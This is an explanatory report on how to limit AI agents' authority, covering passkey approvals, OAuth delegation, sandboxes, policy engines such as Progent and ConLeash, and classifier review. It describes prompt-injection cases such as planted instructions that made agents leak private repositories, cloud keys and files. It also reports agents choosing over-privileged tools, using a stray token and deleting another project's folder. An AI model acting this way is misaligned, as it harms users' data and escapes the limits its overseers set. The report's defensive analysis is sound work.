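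Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for an approval that protects against a compromised agent. The agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. A "yes" in the agent's chat window fails the first condition if the agent, or anyone else who can write there, could have sent it. A one-time code sent to the user's phone fails the second because it contains nothing about the action and would also work for a different one.

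A service can use a passkey, a login credential whose secret key stays on the user's device, to confirm that the user approved a specific action. The service sends the device a challenge, the user taps to agree, and the device signs the challenge with the key. An agent on another machine can't produce this signature. If the challenge also includes a hash of the proposed action, the signature is valid only for that action. Banks in Europe already follow a similar rule for remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes.

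The tap doesn't prove that the user knew what they were signing. The device signs the challenge without displaying it, so the user sees only what the web page shows, and the gateway still has to build that page from the real request. A passkey kept on the agent's machine isn't independent of the agent either. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, approval on a second device added no measurable protection beyond a trustworthy prompt on the agent's machine, which suggests most of the protection came from the prompt. A second device should help more if an attacker controls the whole machine. It also leaves a signed record that outsiders can verify, which none of the ten agent runtimes in the paper's audit produced.

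Asking users for a tap on every request would cause the fatigue that careful prompts are meant to avoid. Biometric Update's article treats a signed-in session as enough for routine requests and reserves passkeys and live biometric checks for riskier ones.

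## The case for narrowing what the agent can reach

An action the agent can't perform needs no prompt. This is the main argument for starting with the credential and the data behind it.

Microsoft took this position in July 2026, advising companies to treat each agent as an account holder with its own identity, roles and limits. In September, Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reported similar advice from Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several security products at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Eric Johnson, a fellow at the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists. They write that "the model is never the control." They are concerned about agents whose system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) tells them to show each user only what that user is allowed to see. Anyone who talks the model out of that instruction can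 see more.

### A separate identity for the agent

Microsoft wants each agent to have its own account, with a named owner and a written purpose. Companies commonly let several agents share a key instead, or reuse an old service account (one that belongs to a program). If five agents share a key, the log can't show which of them deleted a file, and the company can't cut off one agent without stopping the other four.

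The account then receives roles that match small units of work, such as "create a draft ticket", instead of a whole department's access. Microsoft recommends limiting each role by place, data and operation. For example, an agent that sorts support tickets might be able to access one team's workspace, see only tickets without a confidential label, and write drafts but not export the customer list.

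Roles like these tend to grow. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the first job only involves reading. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access, and grants a broader role than it intended instead of designing a new one. Microsoft suggests separate roles for reading and writing, regular access reviews, and new approval when the agent's work changes materially. It also wants every service to check the agent's role and scope on each call, since a service that relies on an earlier check will accept anything that check missed.

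Giving an agent an identity doesn't by itself limit what it can reach. Michael Scott, the chief information security officer at the data-security company Immuta, makes this point in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He would ask a vendor to show what happens when a properly identified agent requests data that its task doesn't require. Some products prevent the access, while others only report it afterwards. Scott works for a vendor, but a buyer can run this test on any product, including Immuta's.

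### Limits from both the user and the agent

An agent that acts for a user should have at most the permissions that the user holds and the agent's own role also allows. If U is the set of permissions the user holds and A is the set the role allows, that limit is U ∩ A.

Suppose a company's assistant for personnel questions has a role that lets it read everyone's leave records. A manager can read the leave and salary records of the ten people in her team. When the assistant works for her, it can read only those ten people's leave records. It can't read their salary records, because its role doesn't cover salaries, or another team's leave records, because she has no access to them.

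Without the user's limit, the assistant is a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler. An employee could ask it for records he can't open himself. Rittenhouse and Johnson rule this out by barring an agent from any record that the person it acts for can't get through the ordinary application. Without the agent's limit, the assistant can do everything the manager can. Scott objects because agents finish tasks in ways that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions, so he would trust them less than the employees who use them.

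A service can apply both limits only if it can identify both the user and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) specifies a way to do this. The program that runs the agent sends the authorisation server one token that identifies the user and another that identifies the agent, and requests access to a particular service and scope. If the server's policy permits the combination, the server issues a new token that identifies the user in its "sub" field and the agent in its "act" field. The user's original token can also contain a "may_act" field that names who may act for them, which lets the server reject any other agent.

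Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation. It lets the service record that the assistant opened a file on the manager's behalf, and refuse the assistant something it would allow the manager. They contrast it with impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the user, so the service can't distinguish the manager from her assistant.

The specification defines the fields but leaves policy to whoever deploys it. It doesn't require the server to calculate U ∩ A or to make the new token narrower than the old one, and the exchange doesn't normally cancel the old token. An agent that exchanges the user's broad token for a narrow one therefore has both, so the exchange does little good unless it happens in a component whose credentials the agent can't read.

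OAuth's support for agents is also uneven across token formats. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications provide the components but no consistent way to represent a delegated agent across these formats, or to mark what type of entity is acting. The profile it proposes is still an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit and which has no standing as a standard.

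### Asking for one action on one resource

An OAuth scope is usually a short label, such as "repo". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, argue that such labels work for simple requests like reading a user's profile, but can't express permission to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. They added an "authorization_details" parameter, which contains a list of structured requests. Each request has a service-defined type and may specify actions, locations, kinds of data and the identifier of a single resource.

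The table compares the two styles for summarising the open issues in one repository. The detailed request uses invented names and would work only with a service that had defined such a type.

| | Broad scope | Detailed request |
|---|---|---|
| What the client asks for | `scope: repo` | `type: repository_issues`<br>`actions: ["list", "read"]`<br>`identifier: "acme/booking-app"` |
| Operations allowed | Reading and writing code, issues and more | Listing and reading issues |
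| Repositories covered | All those the user can reach | `acme/booking-app` |
| A planted instruction to copy private code from another repository | The service accepts the request | The service refuses the request |
| The developer's next task is to post a comment | The token already allows it | The client has to ask for more |

A detailed request covers every combination of the values it lists. A client that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" requests all four combinations. If it only needs to read contacts and change photos, it can send two separate requests and receive two rights instead of four.

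A client can sometimes request access without specifying the resource. In one of the examples from Lodderstedt and colleagues, an application asks to read a medical record without having the record's number. The user picks the record on the consent screen, and the authorisation server adds its identifier to the grant. A coding assistant could likewise ask to read issues and let the developer choose the repository, which removes one reason for requesting access to every repository.

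The server must reject a request that contains an unknown type or field, so a misspelt restriction produces an error instead of a token without the restriction. But there is no standard way to tell whether one detailed request is broader than another, because "write" may include "read" in one service but not in another. General-purpose software therefore can't confirm that a new request stays within an old one unless it has rules for that service.

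### Filtering records before they reach the model

Tokens restrict which services an agent can use, but a company assistant often works from one large store of documents that many employees share. A program searches the store and adds what it finds to the model's context window, the text the model uses to write an answer. If the search runs under an account that can open everything, the system prompt may be all that keeps a confidential document out of the answer.

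Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend applying the user's permissions when the program retrieves documents. The search runs within the company's existing access system, which may grant access by role or by attributes such as a document's sensitivity. The program removes anything the user can't open before the text enters the context window. Because the model never receives those documents, neither a clever question nor a planted instruction can extract them from it.

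Filtering data by the user's access rights protects other people's data from the user, but it does much less to protect the user's own data from an attacker. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the agent leaked private repositories that the account owner was allowed to read, so such a filter would not have stopped the leak. That required a limit based on the task, which concerned only the public repository.

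### AC4A's permissions for APIs and web pages

Some agents send requests to a service's API, the interface it provides for other programs, while others use the service through a web browser, as a person would. A token that restricts API requests may have no effect on a browser agent, because that agent works inside the user's logged-in session. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that applies the same permissions to both kinds of agent.

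An AC4A permission pairs a resource with an action. Resources form a hierarchy. A calendar, for example, divides into years, months and days, so permission to read June 2026 covers every day in that month. It doesn't allow the agent to create an event in June or to read July.

When the agent calls an API, AC4A intercepts the call and passes its arguments to a function written by the calendar's developers, which returns the permissions the call requires. AC4A then subtracts whatever the user's granted permissions cover. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead; otherwise, AC4A blocks it. For example, a call to read events from June to August would fail if the user had granted access only to June and July, because August would remain.

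For a browser agent, a configuration file links parts of a web page to resources and actions. AC4A hides the parts that the agent has no permission for before the agent sees the page. An agent with read access to June can see that month's calendar but not the "save" button for a new event. Parts of the page that the file doesn't mention stay visible. This is practical because most of a page is headings and menus, but if a site adds a panel of private information, the agent can see it until someone updates the file.

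The permission belongs to the resource, so it applies whichever tool the agent uses. This addresses the "always allow" problem in the sales-folder example, because the agent would need separate permission to read the home directory even if the user had approved the search tool for the sales folder.

Sharma and Grossman evaluated AC4A with two case studies. In a game of noughts and crosses, the agent could play freely but needed permission to view or delete the records of earlier games. In a more realistic task, an agent had to find a free date in Outlook Calendar, book a flight on Expedia and pay from a digital wallet. After the user granted read access to June, AC4A still blocked requests to read July and to add an event on 29 June. It blocked the booking until the user granted permission to book that specific flight, and then blocked access to the credit card. The same permissions worked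 for the API agent and the browser agent.

These case studies show that the mechanism works in situations the researchers set up, where they deliberately made the requests that AC4A should block and created the permissions by hand. They report no success rate over a larger set of tasks, and they didn't study whether users choose sensible permissions. AC4A also relies on the developers' function being correct. If the function lists only January for a call that also reads into February, AC4A lets the call through.

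Sharma and Grossman regard writing and maintaining these functions and files as the biggest practical limitation. Some limits are also hard to express, such as allowing a purchase only if it costs less than $200. A permission on a resource also covers anything the developers later add beneath it. If they add working hours under each day in a calendar, an agent that could already read the day can now read those too. The researchers present this as a convenience because old permissions continue to work, but it also lets a grant expand without the user doing anything.

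### Passing work to a sub-agent

An agent may start a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the task. Suppose a developer asks an assistant to fix a failing build, and the assistant starts a sub-agent to search the web for the error message. The sub-agent needs web access but not the developer's GitHub token. If it inherits the token, an attacker who plants an instruction on any page it visits can direct it to change the developer's code.

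Scott therefore wants each sub-agent to receive only what its part of the work requires. At a minimum, it should never have more authority than the agent that started it. A specialist sub-agent with a more powerful account would break this rule and become another confused deputy, because the first agent could get around its own limits by asking the sub-agent to act for it.

Token exchange can narrow authority at each step. A service that receives a token can trade it for one that works only at the next service in the chain. The specification's example token lasts one minute. The new token can also record the chain in nested "act" fields, so that it identifies the user, the current agent and the agents before it.

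However, Jones and colleagues let a service consider only the token's main fields and the current agent when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier agents are listed only for information. A service therefore can't refuse a request on the grounds that an earlier agent in the chain lacked the authority to make it, and anyone who wants authority to shrink along the chain has to reduce it at every exchange. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add that there are no common rules for preserving or validating the chain as it passes between systems. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also an Internet-Draft, they propose six formats for doing so.

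Scott argues that the record matters because an employee may make a legitimate request and never learn which systems the agents opened to fulfil it.

### Agents often choose the more powerful tool

Narrow permissions would matter less if agents used only the authority they needed. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios has a task and six simulated tools that can each complete it, but three of the tools have broader access, make larger changes or skip safeguards. One scenario asks the agent to change an employee's manager. Three tools do this through the normal personnel system, with its checks and audit log. Of the other three, one writes directly to the database and another uses master credentials to update every company directory.

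The first attempt to use a lower-privilege tool can fail with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent then has five turns to try again, switch tools or stop. A case counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in five scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after a single lower-privilege tool failed and in 35 after two failed.

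Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its over-privileged tool choices. After such training, one small model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues had more success training models specifically to prefer lower-privilege tools, which lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities.

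It takes less work to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models. They added a note to each tool's description that classed it as "read", "write" or "administer" and rated its privilege from 1 to 10. In the main runs, every lower-privilege tool failed on the first attempt and worked on the second.

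The notes about privilege reduced premature use of powerful tools in every model that did it often enough to measure. The largest drop was for Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1%. Notes about response times, in the same format, produced no such reduction, so the models were responding to the information about privilege, not just to extra text.

On most models, though, the notes mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. The agent tried all three lower-privilege tools, got three errors and then used a powerful one. The benchmark's measure doesn't count these cases, so it makes some models look more restrained than they are. Without any notes, Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool prematurely in 18.0% of scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3%.

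Combining the notes with an instruction to follow least privilege and retry at the same level worked better. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without using a powerful tool, up from 18.8% with neither. But for five of the eight models, no combination raised that share above a third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low share for a different reason. It usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is a safe way to fail.

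The rates for individual models should be treated with caution, since Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and the follow-up measured 12.9% on the same scenarios. The tools were also simulated, and newer models may choose better. A model that turns to an administrator's tool during an outage is behaving much as a hurried engineer would. The costs in the follow-up also separated the two groups of tools perfectly, and labels in a real product might not.

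Even so, both studies found the behaviour in several families of models, with no attacker involved. In these scenarios, withholding the three powerful tools would have prevented it completely, and the agent could still have finished every task by trying again. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using the notes alongside enforced limits, not instead of them.

### When a service offers only broad scopes

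A company can't grant a narrow permission that the service doesn't offer. PocketOS's founder wanted a token that could only manage web addresses, and Railway had none. Detailed requests don't solve this, because each service has to define the types it accepts and enforce them. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) notes that the specification also gives clients no standard description of those types, so developers have to agree on the details with each service separately. That is manageable for a bank and its partners but awkward for an agent that may connect to dozens of services.

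The company can put its own tool server in front of the service. The server keeps the broad token and offers the agent only a few operations, such as listing the issues in one repository. The agent's effective authority then depends on those operations instead of the token. Microsoft likewise recommends a curated set of tools, with explicit approval for high-impact ones.

This works only if the agent can't get the token another way. PocketOS's agent found one in a file unrelated to its job, and even a carefully designed tool server would have made no difference while the agent could read that file. The server also has more power than its callers, so a mistake in its checks can expose everything the token allows. AC4A shows that outsiders can add narrow permissions to a service, since Sharma and Grossman wrote a working configuration for Outlook without Microsoft's help. But such a configuration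 can stop working, or stop protecting something, whenever the site changes.

If the agent must have a broad token, a company can still limit the damage. Rittenhouse and Johnson call for unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. PocketOS had no such backups.

### When reading is enough to do harm

A read-only agent can't delete a database, but it can still disclose its contents. Rittenhouse and Johnson say the danger is greatest when a single agent has access to sensitive data, reads content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. An instruction planted in the untrusted content can then make the agent send the data out. They advise companies not to give any one component all three capabilities.

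The agent in Invariant Labs' demonstration had all three, and removing its access to the private repositories would have made it safe for it to read a stranger's issue. Splitting the work between two sub-agents, one that reads public issues and one that handles private code, can have the same effect. The separation is weaker if the first sub-agent passes its findings to the second as text, because that text can include a planted instruction.

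Narrow access doesn't always hide the information just outside it, either. Sharma and Grossman describe an agent that can see this week's calendar but not next week's. If an event this week is labeled "weekly", the agent can infer where the user will be at the same time next week.

Some useful agents need all three capabilities. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, search the user's private correspondence and send replies. Its owner can limit it to one mailbox or exclude a folder of medical letters, but it couldn't do its job without all three. The remaining protection has to come from checks on what it sends and to whom.

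## The case for fixed rules that check each action

Suppose the owner of an email assistant wants it to write only to people in her address book. She could put this in the assistant's instructions, or she could have a program between the assistant and the mail service check each recipient against the address book and refuse to send to anyone else. People who favour fixed rules prefer the program. They think ordinary code outside the model should decide whether to allow each tool call, and should refuse any call the rules don't cover.

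A rule written in code gives the same answer to the same call, whatever text the model has read. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step in the prompt was to read the employee's Amazon cloud keys, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, checking whether the action fit the user's wishes would have revealed nothing suspicious. Either blocking connections to unknown addresses or denying the agent access to the folder that held the keys would have stopped the theft.

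A second model that checks the first shares some of its weakness. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points to attacks in which planted text compromises the defending model too, and argues for deterministic enforcement for this reason.

### Allow, ask and deny

A policy engine is a program that compares each proposed call with a list of standing rules. In Claude Code, these are allow, ask and deny rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.

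When rules overlap, a deny rule overrides an allow rule, even a narrower one. Suppose a company denies every command that begins with "aws", the program for managing Amazon's cloud services. A developer can't add a narrower rule to allow one harmless listing command. This is inflexible, but the company can be sure that no later allow rule will undo the ban. Denying a whole tool also removes it from the model's list of tools, so the model never proposes it.

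In Anthropic's kit for developers who build their own agents, the engine checks deny and ask rules before the permission mode, so a deny rule still blocks a call when the user has switched prompts off.

The engine also needs a default for calls that match no rule. Suppose a tool server adds an operation that transfers a repository to another owner, and nobody at the company notices. If the engine runs every call that no rule denies, the agent can transfer the repository. The worst result of refusing every call that no rule allows is an unfinished task that somebody will probably complain about.

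### Progent's rules on arguments

A rule that names only a tool is often too coarse, as the "always allow" button showed. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is an early system for agents, with rules that also cover a call's arguments. It checks the rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and blocks any call that matches neither.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email, which are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. By then the rules allow the agent to read the 20 latest emails and to send Slack messages to the user's own account. No rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the forwarding and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

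Progent's conditions can compare numbers, so a rule could allow a payment only if the amount is at most $200. An agent could still make 50 payments of $200, because the condition checks only the current call. To limit the total spent, or the number of payments in an hour, a program has to keep a tally from one call to the next.

Nobody could write separate rules by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. The model may propose changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas, then compares the old rules with the new ones. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

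A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If a proposed policy would allow even one call that the current policy blocks, the change needs approval. Restricting Slack messages to the user's account allows nothing new, so it goes through automatically. Adding permission to send email needs approval, even if the model that drafts the rules proposed it because of a planted instruction.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. Progent lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agent completed about as many of its real tasks as before.

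These tests used GPT-4o, now an old model. They accepted every proposed expansion of the rules to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing. The results therefore mainly show that a model can draft good rules. The rules it drafted before any updates were enough to cut AgentDojo's rate to 2.5%.

The solver would matter more with a more careful user. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so the user would see few prompts, but each would concern a request for more authority, possibly one caused by a stranger's text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text may lead Progent's updates to relax the rules. The solver stops this from happening without approval, but a person may still approve the change.

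Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. A seller might plant text that persuades a shopping agent to choose its product over equally valid ones, and the purchase would satisfy every rule.

### What a sandbox adds

Rules on arguments work best when a tool has separate fields, such as "recipient" and "amount". Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, and the same action can be written as many different commands. A rule that denies commands beginning with "git push", which publishes code, doesn't match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. An allow rule can allow too much. If a developer allows every command that begins with "devbox run", which runs other commands inside a development environment, the agent can use it to delete the current folder. Anthropic says a rule on command text isn't a security boundary around a program, and recommends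 a sandbox to limit file and network access.

A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict what a program can do, however the agent phrased the command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code. A command can read and change files in the working folder but can't change anything outside it. It can reach the internet only through a proxy, which passes on requests only to approved addresses. The same limits apply to any program the command starts. This closes much of the gap left by approved scripts that contact other services. A similar sandbox would have stopped the PocketOS agent's request to Railway, unless someone had already approved Railway's address.

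Because a command inside the sandbox can do less damage, it usually doesn't need a prompt. Anthropic says the sandbox reduced prompts by 84%.

A list of approved addresses can still allow more than its author intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so their address was on its approved list. An outside report showed how an attacker could exploit this with a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that screened Claude's requests checked only the address. Anthropic concluded that approving an address permits every operation available there. The proxy now also rejects requests that don't carry the session's own token.

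Sandboxes also differ in who, if anyone, can make an exception. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, so a tired user can still approve one that runs outside. Anthropic chose a stricter design for the first version of Cowork, because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. The whole agent ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could access only the folders the user had selected, and no component could let a command run outside it.

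### ConLeash's boundaries

A sandbox usually has the same limits all day, while the user's tasks change. ConLeash, which Li and colleagues presented in May 2026, lets the user set limits as the work goes on. It sits between the host and the tool servers and first turns each call into a "boundary" with four parts:

- the input scope, such as one file, its folder or the whole disk
- the output destination, such as the agent's own context or an outside address
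- whether the data is sensitive
- the call's effects, such as reading, writing, deleting or running code

ConLeash then compares the boundary with the user's rules. If the call breaks a fixed prohibition, ConLeash blocks it, whatever else the user has approved. If the call falls inside an approved boundary, it runs. Otherwise, the user gets a prompt. For a call with boundary b = (i, o, t, e) and an approved boundary b′ = (i′, o′, t′, e′), the test is

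b ⊑ b′ if and only if i ⊑ i′, o ⊑ o′, t ⊑ t′ and e ⊑ e′,

where ⊑ means "is no broader than". All four parts have to pass. Permission to read a folder covers reading one file in it, but not deleting that file or reading the rest of the disk.

Li and colleagues apply this test to the sales-folder example. The user first types the prohibition "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". The agent then asks to search /project/sales/ for a price. No rule covers this request yet, so ConLeash offers the user several scopes, including the current file and the whole folder. The user chooses the folder, so the approved boundary now covers reading from it into the agent's context, and further searches there run without a prompt.

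Later the agent tries to search the whole home directory with the same tool. The input scope is broader than the folder, so the test fails and the user gets another prompt.

Suppose the user approves this search too, and the agent finds a sensitive file, compresses it and tries to email the archive to someone outside. ConLeash passes the "sensitive" label from the file to the archive, so compressing the data doesn't hide where it came from. The email breaks the prohibition, so ConLeash blocks it without asking the user, even if they have approved the mail tool.

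Ordinary code makes the comparison, but a language model first reads each call and fills in the four parts of the boundary. If the model labels a call wrongly, the code produces the wrong result every time. The model is also slow, taking 4.69 seconds per call in the tests, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for the rules. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing the labels in advance would remove most of the delay.

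Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 traces, or sequences of tool calls. These were largely generated by a language model from the tool descriptions of 13 real MCP servers, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of escalations, meaning calls that went beyond an approved boundary or broke a prohibition. It flagged every call that went beyond an approved boundary, but let through 15 of the 356 steps that broke a prohibition. Prohibitions are meant to be absolute, and they always override other rules once ConLeash recognises a violation, but it can't recognise a violation that its rule language can't describe.

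The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. By their count, 291 of the 1,435 tool calls crossed a boundary. ConLeash detected 278 of these (95.5%), while "Always allow" detected none. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted another project's folder. ConLeash would have referred that deletion to the user.

In both tests, the researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to decide what counted as a crossing. The results show that the program applies this definition consistently, but not how many of the 291 crossings would have bothered the developers. Some developers may have been happy for the agent to work in a second folder.

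Sixteen people tried ConLeash alongside ordinary prompts in sessions of about an hour. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, where each permission had a boundary, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts, where a lasting permission covered the whole tool. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants typed in their own words, failing on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

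The study had only 16 participants, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and one of the researchers moderated each session by video call. It compared the two kinds of prompt using recorded tool calls instead of the participants' own work. An hour is also too short to show whether people would start choosing the broadest option once they got used to the prompts. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts.

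### Limits on combinations

A rule that checks one call at a time may miss dangers that arise only from a combination of calls. Each of the three capabilities behind Invariant Labs' leak, for example, can be harmless without the others. Ji and colleagues compare such cases to two phone apps that work together. One can read the user's email password but can't use the internet, while the other has internet access but no password. If the first app passes the password to the second, the second has both the password and internet access.

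Rules can deal with this by tracking how data moves. Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, labels each agent, tool and document store in advance and records the information that passes between them. Its rules apply to the whole path the information takes, so it can treat a message differently depending on what the agent read before writing it. In the researchers' tests, no attack succeeded and the agent completed as many tasks as it did without protection. But they assumed that the tools were trustworthy and that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them to, so the result doesn't cover an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake.

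A simpler approach is to limit what an agent can access in one session. The "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of three things per session: untrusted content, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. If an agent already has two, revoking its access to a private repository doesn't make it safe to grant the third, because the code it has read is still in its context. The program that enforces the limit therefore has to keep a record of everything the agent has had access to since the session began.

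### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues built this rule into a proposal called elastic least privilege. A program called the issuer controls the agent's credentials and applies four limits. The baseline is the small amount of authority the agent always has. The envelope, which the agent's owner sets, is the most authority the agent can acquire without a policy change. The ceiling consists of operations and combinations that nobody can approve during a task, however small the request. The budget is a stock of units that refills at a steady rate. The agent uses some of these units for every minute it holds authority above the baseline.

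The price of extra authority rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. Let φ be the share of the combination's properties that the session already has. The issuer multiplies the price by

s = 1/(1 − φ).

With one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and s = 1/(2/3) = 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and s = 1/(1/3) = 3. With all three, φ would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero, but the issuer refuses the third property before it calculates a price.

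In the paper's illustration, read permission uses one unit a minute before the multiplier, and write permission uses three. An agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has already read issues from strangers, which gives it one property and a multiplier of 1.5, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the public repository would add a way to send data out and raise the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

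The agent can see these prices before it chooses. In the illustration, it reads the code first, requests write access once it finds the fault, and gives up both permissions when it finishes. This costs 93 units, including a small surcharge for repeated requests, and the agent has write access for six minutes. Taking both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would have cost 240 units.

The budget also works as a rate limit. In a second illustration, an agent that is supposed to summarize issues follows a planted instruction to request access to one private repository after another. After eight, the remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and the owner gets a single request covering 22 repositories. The agent also tries to create a public pull request, which the ceiling blocks because the session already has the other two properties.

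Parkinson and colleagues credit the ceiling rather than the budget with preventing the leak. The agent still read eight private repositories, and disclosing their contents would have taken seconds. The researchers would therefore put irreversible actions under the ceiling or require approval each time.

The ceiling can also block legitimate work. A developer who wants to move private code into a public project would need either an exception from the owner or a trusted process that checks the code and passes it to a separate session.

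Elastic least privilege is a proposal that has not been tested in the field. The numbers come from a short simulation whose settings the researchers chose to make the model's behaviour visible. They don't know whether planners will respond to the prices, or whether an agent might save units by leaving its task unfinished. The limits also hold only if every credential comes through the issuer, so they would not cover a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS.

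### The work that rules require

Critics say fixed rules take too much work and still leave gaps. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. Someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

Anthropic first ran Cowork's local tool servers inside its virtual machine, but updates to the machine broke software the servers depended on, and some servers needed a database that ran outside it. Anthropic moved the servers out, so users and administrators have to decide which ones to trust. Companies' security teams also complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Cowork lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

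Fixed rules are also hard to write without gaps. When a user turns on Claude Code's auto mode, the program drops allow rules that would let the agent run any code, such as a rule that covers every Python command. Anthropic says its list of such rules will inevitably be incomplete.

Refusal by default makes gaps in the rules less dangerous, because an action that nobody thought of doesn't run. It also makes the gaps more annoying, and a developer whose agent keeps stopping may add a rule that allows almost everything, as many Claude Code users have done. Progent and ConLeash try to reduce the work before people reach that point. Progent uses a language model to draft the rules, and ConLeash uses one to label the calls, so the model's mistakes can affect the part of each system that is supposed to be fixed.

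A rule language may also lack distinctions that people care about. ConLeash can't reliably enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events", because it can't distinguish a company's own email addresses from others. It also can't express "allow this for today". Its developers could add both features, but someone would then have to keep a list of company addresses up to date.

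## The case for letting a second model approve actions

People who favour classifier review want a separate model to judge each action against what the user asked for. They argue that a rule covers only what its author foresaw, and that a user who has clicked "allow" all morning may have stopped reading. A language model that has read the conversation can often tell a colleague's email address from an outsider's, for example, which ConLeash can't do without a list.

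Anthropic describes two actions that the classifier blocked while its own staff were using Claude Code. In one session, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A company might not want a rule against either action, because administrators do sometimes grant that role and developers publish files on such sites every day.

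OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues against letting an agent review its own actions. Training pushes the agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat an approval step as another obstacle. A separate model only has to decide whether a proposed action should run.

### How far classifier review has spread

Anthropic introduced auto mode, its version of classifier review, in March 2026 as a preview for companies on the Team plan. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that an administrator had to approve it first. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall's *PSA* (2026) confirmed that day. Anthropic justified the change with tests in which, it says, auto mode did at least as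 well as human reviewers.

Auto mode has since become the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, starting with version 2.1.283, according to Anthropic's documentation. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps within a week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can still choose another mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

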